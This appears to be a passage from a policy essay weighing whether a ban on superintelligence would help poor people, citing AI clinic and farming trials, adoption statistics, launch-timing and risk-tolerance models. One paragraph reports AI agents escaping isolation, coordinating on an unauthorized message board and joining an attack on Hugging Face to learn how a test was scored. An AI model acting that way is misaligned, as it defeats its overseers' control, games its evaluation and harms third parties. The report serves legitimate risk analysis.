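Tests of AI in poorer countries give some idea of what permitted AI can add. One series took place at Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It reads an officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing.

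*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The benefit to patients was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

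Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients benefited. Their randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who between them saw 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

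The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because treatment rarely failed in either group. Penda also audits its officers' work closely, so the tool might help more in a rural public clinic, where care is worse. But the officers made limited use of good advice. Experts who examined 1,000 red warnings judged about 92 per cent safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers fully followed fewer than 20 per cent of the warnings and ignored 23 per cent. Korom and colleagues had found that officers made better use of the tool once Penda actively encouraged them, which suggests that the benefit depends on management as well as on the model.

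AI advice can also widen gaps among poor people. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could consult a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp, while the rest received a standard business guide. There was no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already weak did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those with stronger businesses may have done over 15 per cent better. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The adviser therefore seems to have been unable to make up for an owner's poor judgement or identify which of its suggestions would suit a struggling business.

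AI weather forecasts have reached far more people. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, which matters because a dry spell soon after planting can kill a crop. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combined two AI weather models with a statistical model of when the rains usually start. Several weeks ahead, the AI models alone could not reliably beat what a farmer could infer from past years and from the rains not having come yet. The combined system could, with about 15 per cent less error one week ahead and a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead.

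There is less evidence of how the forecasts affected farmers. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports that in phone surveys in two states, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. The surveys had no comparison group, so some of these farmers might have changed their plans without the forecasts. A randomised trial in Odisha, which the non-profit Precision Development outlines in *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, compared farmers who received voice calls and text messages with farmers who received only texts, so it can measure the value of the calls but not of the forecast itself.

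An earlier trial offers better evidence, although it used a forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research rather than the AI system. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, randomly divided 250 villages in the state of Telangana into groups that received a forecast, insurance or neither. Given the forecast, farmers who had expected the rains too early planted 22 per cent less land than similar farmers without it. Those who had expected the rains too late planted about 21 per cent more and were a third more likely to grow crops for sale. Food consumption per person rose by 7 per cent. The effect on farm profits was unclear, partly because floods destroyed many crops that July.

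A forecast can help a farmer who has land, seed and the freedom to choose when to plant, because she mainly lacks information. The clinic and business trials involved people who needed more than information, and their results were correspondingly weaker. Both trials also used models that are now far behind the best. AI Consult can run on any model, so Penda could switch to a better one. But the best replacements would be illegal under the broad reading of Sanders and Casar's bill.

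### How superintelligence might remove the obstacles

Opponents of a ban can object that these trials provide little evidence about superintelligence. Superintelligence might change a clinic's staff, budget and suppliers, while a tool that advises a clinical officer changes none of them.

Superintelligence could start by making expertise cheap. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for the mostly rich countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Agweyu and colleagues cite research showing that 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had reached the health system. Better care could save many of them without new clinics. The economist Daniel Björkegren adds in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026) that if intelligence became cheap enough,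 people could apply it to problems that were never worth an expert's time. For example, a small workshop could have designs that once required a team of engineers.

Superintelligence might also run public services better. It could predict which clinics will run out of drugs, detect theft from warehouses and help tax offices raise the money to pay nurses. New inventions could also make services easier to provide. A malaria vaccine that gave lifelong protection after one dose and needed no refrigeration would help even in places with few nurses and no reliable electricity. And if machines could do most work, economies might grow so quickly that clinics, roads and power lines became cheap enough for the poorest states. On this view, poor states lack services mostly because they lack skill and money, and superintelligence would supply both.

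The slow spread of older technologies gives this argument some support. The blog Under Development points out that about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still have no electricity, roughly 140 years after it became useful, and concludes that a technology's usefulness does not guarantee that anyone will build what it needs. But the same fact suggests that known measures will keep arriving slowly under a ban, which makes the potential loss from the ban larger.

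Some of this expected gain does not depend on superintelligence. Cheap medical advice is close to what permitted AI already provides, at four cents a patient. The case for superintelligence is stronger for tasks that current AI cannot do, such as inventing that vaccine or making an economy grow several times faster.

### What holds poorer countries back

Rethink Priorities is less hopeful that AI would remove the most important obstacles. It considers geography, institutions and trade, three explanations economists give for why poor countries stay poor. It finds AI most promising against geographic problems such as tropical disease, heat and poor soil, because better drugs, seeds and forecasts would help directly. AI's effect on institutions depends on who is in charge. A competent, honest tax office could use AI to collect more revenue, while an authoritarian government could use it to watch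 its opponents more cheaply. In trade, automation may remove the factory jobs through which many countries have become richer.

Economists call an obstacle "binding" if removing other obstacles achieves little while it remains. For instance, detecting breast cancer early saves few lives where patients cannot get chemotherapy. The researchers suspect that geography is not the binding obstacle to long-run growth in many poorer countries, so AI could save lives there without making those countries much richer. They compare this with M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, which reduced poverty and helped families through bad times but did much less to raise productivity.

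The lives saved count in judging a ban whether or not growth follows. The researchers also chose not to focus on superintelligence, so their analysis does not establish whether it would remove the obstacles they describe. Superintelligence might well overcome a shortage of engineers or money. It would have more trouble with a government that does not want to help its poor citizens, since a president who depends on landowners' support has no use for even a brilliant plan to tax them. Falling costs could help even there, because a government that refuses to spend a tenth of its budget on clinics might agree to spend a hundredth.

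A related argument is that poorer countries have few skilled workers for AI to assist. According to Björkegren, fewer than 10 per cent of workers in low- and middle-income countries are managers, technicians or professionals, compared with 41 per cent in high-income countries. Companies in rich countries can give AI to people who already write reports, analyse data or design products. In low-income countries, about 57 per cent of workers are in agriculture, and better software will not plough their fields or get them a bank loan for fertiliser.

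AI also needs equipment and data that poor people often lack. In sub-Saharan Africa, the cheapest internet-enabled device costs the poorest fifth of people about 99 per cent of a month's income, according to Under Development. Systems trained elsewhere can fail badly. One skin-disease app was about 70 per cent accurate on its developers' own data, which came mostly from light-skinned patients. When researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis only 17 per cent of the time.

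These facts are usually reasons to expect little from AI in poor countries, but they can also support opponents of a ban. If present AI needs skilled people to guide it, permitted AI will do least where such people are scarce. A superintelligence that could work alone would then have more to add in Niger than in Norway. Björkegren sees some promise in this because a shopkeeper with little schooling could ask a fully automated system for a complete marketing plan, but he thinks experts would probably still have to oversee such systems. Permitted AI may provide some of this benefit, since the best existing models already complete long tasks with little guidance.

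*Under Development* objects that an AI that needs no human workers needs no local workers either, so its profits would go to its owners abroad. This objection is serious if poor people are to gain from AI through wages, but less so if they gain as patients and customers. The mother of a sick child doesn't need a share in the company that makes the medicine, as long as she can get it at a price she can afford.

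## Whether the gains would reach poor people

The argument that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths assumes that all of the technology's benefits would reach poor people immediately.

Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of a country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves that question outside the scope of his paper.

### The best wait when the poor receive less

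Under Bostrom's timing formula, the best launch date for poor people is later if they would receive only some of the benefits. The best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀), where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before launch, m₁ is the yearly risk of death after success, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a group of poor people have 40 years of life left and success would give them 60. They might get better vaccines and safer childbirth, for example, but no treatment for ageing. Their m₁ is then 1/60, instead of 1/1,400 with full benefits. If safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 per cent a year, the threshold for launching falls from 19 to 6 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait grows from about 9 years to about 20.

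The smaller the share of the benefits that would reach poor people, the longer they should want to delay a launch to allow more time for safety. Partial delivery reduces what they would gain from a success, but in a catastrophe they would still lose the 40 years of life they already expect.

The table shows the formula's results for other levels of delivery, assuming 40 years of remaining life without superintelligence, a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year. All years count equally.

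| Life expectancy after success | Break-even risk, now or never | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 15% | 11 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 12% | 14 years |
| 60 years | 33% | 6% | 20 years |
| 50 years | 20% | 4% | 24 years |
| 45 years | 11% | 2% | 30 years |

An early launch could therefore help some people at the expense of others. If developers launched immediately at a 50 per cent risk, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 700 for people who would receive the full benefit. It would fall from 40 years to 30 for those whose life expectancy would be only 60 years even if the launch succeeded.

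Even so, poor delivery of the gains does not support a permanent ban. The second group could expect about 50 years of life if the launch came after 20 years, compared with 40 if it never came. In this model, a permanent ban is best for them only if they would gain nothing from success.

The best wait is also shorter if superintelligence would make poor people's lives better as well as longer. If their 60 years were twice as good as life today, it would be about 13 years. Even a small chance of the full benefit shortens the wait considerably when all years have equal value. In the model, a 1.5 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth as much as 20 extra years for certain, and the best wait for someone with a one-in-ten chance is less than 12 years. The longest waits therefore apply only to people who would almost certainly miss out on a cure for ageing. All these figures assume, unrealistically,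 that deaths are spread evenly over time, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### How earlier technologies spread

HIV drugs are a precedent for a life-saving invention reaching poor people last, even though they needed it most. From 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs turned HIV in rich countries from a fatal infection into a manageable one. Treatment cost more than $10,000 a year, and most people with the virus lived in sub-Saharan Africa. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination for $350 a year. Later that year, members of the World Trade Organization affirmed that governments could override patents to protect public health. Two large funders followed, the Global Fund in 2002 and the American programme PEPFAR in 2003.

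At the end of 2003, about 400,000 of the roughly six million people in low- and middle-income countries who needed HIV treatment were receiving it. AIDS killed about two million people the following year. Treatment did not reach half of all people with HIV until 2016, 20 years after it became available in rich countries. By 2024 it reached about three quarters of them.

A similar lag after superintelligence would greatly harm poor people, but its effect on the best launch date depends on how much they value future years. In Bostrom's model, nearly 40 per cent of a group would die during a 20-year lag. If all years count equally, the lag lengthens the best wait before launch by only about two months, because the survivors would gain more than a thousand years of life and a later launch would also delay their treatment. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the lag lengthens the best wait from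 about 11 years to about 18.

COVID-19 vaccines spread much faster than HIV drugs did, but still too slowly for many people. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December 2020. COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half that. Rich governments had already signed contracts for most of the early supply. India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, then restricted exports during its own epidemic. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses by the time it closed in December 2023, but many arrived after the deadliest part of the pandemic.

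Mobile phones are the most encouraging precedent. Landlines served under 2 per cent of adults in much of sub-Saharan Africa, but mobile phones reached about half of the region's adults within two decades, according to Under Development. In March 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a mobile money service. M-Pesa lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2 per cent of Kenyan households. The poorest gained most, especially women.

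Several features helped M-Pesa spread quickly. It met an existing need to send money to relatives without a bank account. It worked on basic phones, and local shopkeepers could handle the cash, so nobody had to build bank branches first. Customers could pay in small amounts, which made serving poor people profitable. *Under Development* adds that the gains stayed with the people who needed them.

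Mobile internet, which requires more of its users, has spread less widely in the same region. About 13 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa live beyond the reach of a mobile broadband signal, and another 60 per cent have a signal but do not use it, partly because of the cost of a suitable phone.

Different benefits of superintelligence could follow different precedents. Medical advice by voice call would have most of the features that helped M-Pesa. A treatment for ageing might resemble HIV drugs, especially if patients had to take it for life and one company held the patent. If the treatment were also hard to manufacture, rich countries might buy the early supply, as they did with COVID vaccines in 2021.

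### Who uses AI now

Current AI has reached poorer countries faster than HIV drugs did, but a smaller share of people use it there than in richer countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 15.4 per cent in the Global South used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures were 28.8 and 16.2 per cent, according to a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

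The gap in AI use between the North and the South grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, and both reports describe it as widening. But use rose by about 5 per cent in each group, so people in the North remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI.

AI use in the poorest countries is well below the Southern average. According to Microsoft's first *AI Diffusion Report*, the gap widens sharply among countries with a GDP per person below $20,000. Some of the least developed countries had rates below 10 per cent in 2025. Language contributes to the gap. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict.

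These estimates are uncertain. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft starts from anonymous data on the use of its own products and adjusts for how many people have computers and phones. Other methods give very different results. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a survey in which 97.5 per cent of Kenya's online adults had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world, but notes that another major report put use in Kenya at 8.7 per cent. The higher figure leaves out everyone who is offline, including many of the poorest Kenyans.

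The number of users also doesn't show how much they use AI. Under Development cites figures showing that use of Anthropic's Claude per person is about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. About two billion people still have no internet access (Bika 2026, *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*).

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends that poorer countries adopt "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. These tools need little electricity or computing power, so they could spread much as M-Pesa did. They are also the AI that a ban on superintelligence would be least likely to prohibit. A ban may therefore leave mostly intact the benefits that could reach poor people soonest.

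### How the gains could arrive

Some benefits could arrive as public knowledge. A farmer who uses a better planting method doesn't stop others from using it, and copying a vaccine's formula costs almost nothing. Even a company that tried to keep its discoveries private might fail, because secrets leak and patents expire. But people also need the means to act on what they know. Under Development describes an experiment in which Indian textile firms received free, hands-on management advice. Their productivity rose by 17 per cent, but slowly, and most firms never adopted freely available practices without such help.

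The owners of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon may have good reason to keep it secret. They could still share its benefits, for instance by supplying a finished vaccine without publishing the biological methods behind it.

Lower prices could help poor people without anyone intending to help them. If machines made medicine, solar panels and fertiliser very cheaply, and sellers competed, even a family with little money could buy more. A company with no rivals could keep its prices high. Poor families would also need an income, and roads and shops that connect them to the market. A labourer whose wages fell faster than prices would be able to buy less. Some prices could even rise, since people in a much richer world might want more land, energy and minerals than it could easily supply.

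Transfers would give poor people money or services funded by AI profits. Mobile money has made cash easier to send, so the harder task is persuading someone to pay. According to *Under Development*, the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI and own all fifty top-ranked models. Unless ownership spreads, most profits will go to companies that those two governments can tax. Few of the world's poorest people live in either country, so a large transfer would depend on American and Chinese leaders choosing to spend the money abroad.

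Access agreements would instead guarantee poorer countries a supply of AI systems, computing power or new products on set terms. There are several proposals for international partnerships to share computing power and train people to use it, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a global fund for AI. COVAX was an agreement of this kind, and its failures in 2021 suggest that the organisers of a better one would have to secure their share of supply before rich buyers took it and ensure that no single government could block exports.

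Public knowledge and lower prices could benefit poor people even if the leading countries were indifferent to them. But transfers and access agreements need continuing support from people who could withdraw it, and the recipients would have little power to object. In 2025 the American government froze much of its foreign aid, which disrupted HIV treatment more than two decades after it launched PEPFAR, its global HIV program.

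### Whether everyone is entitled to a share

The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including AI, so sharing the gains would be a duty. By material benefit, they mean goods or services that a person can actually enjoy. An app would not count for a farmer in Niger who lacks the smartphone and electricity to use it. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build AGI.

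In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. By contrast, when Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The design has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

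Their claim rests on five arguments:

1. Human rights include health, food and education, and people increasingly depend on advanced technology to secure them.
2. People should do something extraordinarily good if they can do it at little cost to themselves.
3. It is unfair that life chances depend so heavily on where someone is born, and technology has a large effect on those chances.
4. Inventors draw on knowledge that people all over the world have built up over centuries, so they owe something in return.
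5. The rules of the world economy bind everyone and treat many poor people unjustly, and those who benefit from these rules should help to correct the result.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that none of these arguments is enough on its own. The argument from human rights no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. The argument from shared knowledge may not cover a remote fishing community that contributed nothing to AI. Critics can also object that advanced AI is expensive to build, so sharing its benefits is a real sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the sacrifice is small compared with what the world would gain. They also allow inventors to earn more than others, and reject only the claim that inventors have a right to keep all the benefits.

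The argument from human rights is probably the strongest for people in extreme poverty, because its main limitation does not apply to them. It is also hard to deny that a company with a cheap cure for malaria should let a dying child have it. It is harder to say how much the company owes and who should make it pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave open which institutions should share out the gains.

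Even if poor people have a right to share in the gains from superintelligence, that does not settle whether a ban would be good for them. Opponents can say that a ban withholds something they are entitled to. Supporters can reply that a right to share in an invention does not include a right to have it invented, especially if the attempt might kill everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention, but do not develop, the idea that developers may owe compensation to people they expose to risk. On that view, a company that launched superintelligence without a plan for delivering its benefits to poor people would wrong them both by endangering them without their consent and by withholding what they were owed.

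### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a way to turn such a duty into a contract. Under their windfall clause, an AI company would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The best time to sign is before anyone knows which company will succeed, because the promise then costs each company little in expectation. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a related "Windfall Trust" that would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI on behalf of all living people.

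A trust that paid everyone equally would do far less for the poorest than one that paid only them. Suppose a company earned $5 trillion a year and had promised to give away a tenth of it. The $500 billion would come to about $61 for each person alive, or about $600 for each of the 824 million people in extreme poverty if only they received it. The larger payment would add $1.66 a day to their average consumption of $1.95, lifting most of them above the $3 line.

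The clause would pay most if one company had no rivals and kept its prices high, so that customers gained less. If many companies with similar systems competed, their profits would be small and customers would receive most of the benefit. The clause therefore works as insurance against a monopoly, but a monopoly might also be powerful enough to break its promise, move its profits elsewhere or persuade a government to cancel the contract.

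### Whether abundance would make help almost free

Opponents of a ban can reply that none of these arrangements would need much generosity. If superintelligence made the world many times richer, rich people could end poverty at a cost they would hardly notice. Someone who won't give up a tenth of their income might give up a thousandth. Rich countries wouldn't all have to agree either, since one government, company or wealthy donor might be able to pay for everything.

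The cost of ending extreme poverty is already small, however. Raising the average extremely poor person from $1.95 to $3 a day would take $1.05 a day, or about $316 billion a year for 824 million people, which is about half a per cent of the world's total consumption. This assumes that the money would reach exactly the right people at no expense, so the true cost would be higher, but still a small share of world consumption. If the world became ten times richer, the same transfer would cost about a twentieth of a per cent. People have not paid the half a per cent, so poverty evidently persists for reasons other than cost.

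Cost still matters, as the history of HIV treatment suggests. Governments and donors that would not pay $10,000 a year for each patient did pay once the price fell to a few hundred dollars. A similar fall in the cost of clinics, schools and electricity could have the same effect on a larger scale. But HIV drugs became cheap because generic manufacturers undercut the original companies, and because campaigners and governments fought over patents, not simply because the world became richer. Funders then paid for the drugs.

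Abundance would also do little to sway people who have a reason to withhold help, even if it made helping cheaper. The Chamberlens could have shared their forceps at little cost, but they made money by keeping them secret. A government might keep a powerful AI system from foreigners because it feared an enemy would use it, and a dictator might turn away aid that would strengthen his opponents.

The argument from abundance is therefore strongest for goods that are cheap to copy, safe to share and useful to people who own very little, such as a vaccine that needs no refrigeration. Poor people would probably receive many of these goods eventually. The argument is weaker for a long, costly treatment for ageing, which accounts for most of the years of life in Bostrom's calculation.

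## How exposed poor people are to an AI catastrophe and how much risk they could reasonably accept

The calculations so far assume that a failed launch would kill everyone, rich and poor alike. But AI could also cause a smaller catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, an attack on power and payment systems, or a collapse of trade and food supply. Some people would survive, but the poor would often be less likely to.

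### Catastrophes that leave survivors

In a pandemic, a family with savings can stay at home for a month, but a street vendor in Lagos who stops work may run out of food within days. If both fall ill, the family is far more likely to find a doctor and, as COVID showed, to have been vaccinated. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, India lost about 5 per cent of its population and the United States less than 1 per cent. Poorer countries have younger populations, which helped protect them from COVID because it mostly killed old people. But an engineered virus might also kill many young adults, as the 1918 virus did.

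A collapse of trade would hurt poor people mainly through the price of food. Suppose a poor family spends 60 per cent of its income on food and a rich family spends 10 per cent. If food prices doubled, the poor family would need 120 per cent of its income to eat as before, and the rich family 20 per cent. In 2008 the world price of rice roughly tripled within months, partly because several governments restricted exports to protect their own consumers. If a catastrophe destroyed much of the world's harvest, rich countries could outbid poor ones for what was left.

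Attacks on infrastructure might hit rich countries harder at first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. A farmer with no electricity or bank account would hardly notice the first day of a cyberattack on the power grid and the banks. She would suffer later, if fertiliser stopped arriving, the clinic ran out of imported drugs and her son in the city could no longer send money by phone.

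For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the same experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A large cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these estimates are weak evidence about the chance of mass death.

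Forecasts suggest that AI is more likely to kill a large share of humanity than all of it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and about a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave the first outcome about a 2 per cent chance.

Unequal exposure means the same launch can be more dangerous for a poor person than for a rich one. Suppose it carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a further 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills 20 per cent of poor people and 5 per cent of rich people. A poor person's chance of dying is then 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 14 per cent, and a rich person's is 11 per cent.

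This difference supports a ban only if the ban would prevent the catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence would do little to stop a terrorist from designing a virus with AI that was still permitted. If superintelligence could help to control such weapons, as Bostrom suggests, the people most exposed to them would gain most from it. Poor people's exposure is a clearer reason for a ban when the danger comes from superintelligence itself or from the race to build it.

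### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Nobody can calculate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so published figures are informed guesses that vary widely. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI models. Their median was 10 per cent, but they were probably repeating what people have written.

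People who work on AI safety tend to give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting on existential risk put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at a median of 25 per cent, with answers from 5 to 95 per cent, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. The organisers acknowledge that people who choose this work have usually already concluded that the danger is serious. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10 per cent, but thought humans had a significant chance of permanently losing control.

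Prominent individuals disagree just as widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, recently gave a figure of 10 to 20 per cent but said that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

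Some researchers think the 2023 survey exaggerated the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question produced similar medians, three of 5 per cent and one of 10 per cent. That is a good answer to the complaint about wording, but it does not show how people who declined to take part would have answered.

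Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and concluded that it was not an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about a harm that seems certain.

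AI systems have already acted outside the limits their developers set. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The incident shows that large numbers of agents can escape their restrictions and work together, which is part of what a loss of control would require. It is much weaker evidence that AI would try to kill people or be able to do so.

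A decision about a ban depends on the chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, and none of these estimates gives exactly that. Most give the overall chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts that overall chance at 5 per cent, thinks there is an even chance that anyone will build superintelligence, and sees no danger from weaker AI should put the chance of catastrophe if it is built at 10 per cent. One question in the 2023 survey did ask what would follow if machines outperformed humans at every task. Scher and colleagues report that 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

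### Trading risk for growth

How much risk is worth taking depends on what success would bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) studies a society that can become richer by accepting a risk of extinction. He finds that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Economists measure this decline with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, which is called logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year is worth as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling as income rises.

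In Jones's simplest model, people can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Running it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the annual risk. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. This multiple rises as people get richer, and once it reaches ten they should switch the AI off.

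With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and they have accepted a 33 per cent risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the AI were twice as dangerous, they should never start it in either case.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. With a coefficient of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for consumption growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. Even for infinite consumption, they should accept only 7.1 per cent, because well-being from consumption has a ceiling. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, so if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

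Jones concludes that people with low consumption, whether in the poorest countries or in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. But his figures for Americans cannot simply be applied to the poorest. With a coefficient of 2, his formula assigns a negative value to any life lived on less than a seventh of American consumption, about $5,700 a year, which would imply that billions of people would be better off dead. A calculation for poor people needs a lower zero point, the income at which life is worth no more to a person than death.

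### Break-even risks at different incomes

Suppose the zero point is $250 a year, about 70 cents a day. Superintelligence offers everyone a tenfold rise in income but does not change how long they would live. The break-even risk, P, takes the same form as in Bostrom's simplest model, with u, the value of life at a given income, in place of life expectancy:

P = 1 − u(present income)/u(new income).

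With logarithmic utility, u = ln(income/$250). For someone on $1,000 a year, life is worth ln 4 = 1.39 now and would be worth ln 40 = 3.69 after a tenfold rise in income. The break-even risk is 1 − 1.39/3.69, or 62 per cent. For someone on $50,000, it is 1 − ln 200/ln 2,000 = 1 − 5.30/7.60, or 30 per cent.

With a coefficient of 2, u = 1 − 250/income. The poor person's u is 0.75 now and 0.975 after the rise, so the break-even risk is 23 per cent. The rich person's u is already 0.995 and cannot exceed 1, so the break-even risk is only 0.45 per cent.

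| Change in yearly income | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 62% | 23% |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 30% | 0.45% |
| $1,000 to $1,500 | 23% | 10% |
| $1,000 to $800 | None | None |

The risk a poor person could reasonably accept depends heavily on how much of the benefit would reach her. If her income would rise by only half, her break-even risk falls to 23 per cent with logarithmic utility. The figure for a rich person whose income would rise tenfold is 30 per cent, so the rich person should be willing to accept more risk. If the poor person's income would fall, no risk is worth taking unless she would gain something else.

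Better health could raise the break-even risk. If the person on $1,000 would earn $1,500 and live for 60 more years instead of 40, her break-even risk would be 48 per cent with logarithmic utility and 40 per cent with a coefficient of 2. If her income fell to $800 but she gained the same 20 years, her break-even risk would still be 20 per cent with logarithmic utility.

The rich person's 0.45 per cent is too low to take literally. It implies that a year of life is worth almost $10 million to someone on $50,000, about 40 times Jones's estimate for the average American. Logarithmic utility implies a value of about $265,000, close to his estimate. The logarithmic figures are therefore a better guide to the difference between rich and poor, though they may exaggerate how much risk either should accept.

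### Whether low incomes make a gamble reasonable

These results seem to support Bostrom's inference that poor people should want superintelligence sooner because they have less to lose and more to gain. An obvious objection is that the model treats a low income as making life worth less to the person living it. A mother in rural Niger may love her children, enjoy her friends and fear death as much as a lawyer in Geneva does.

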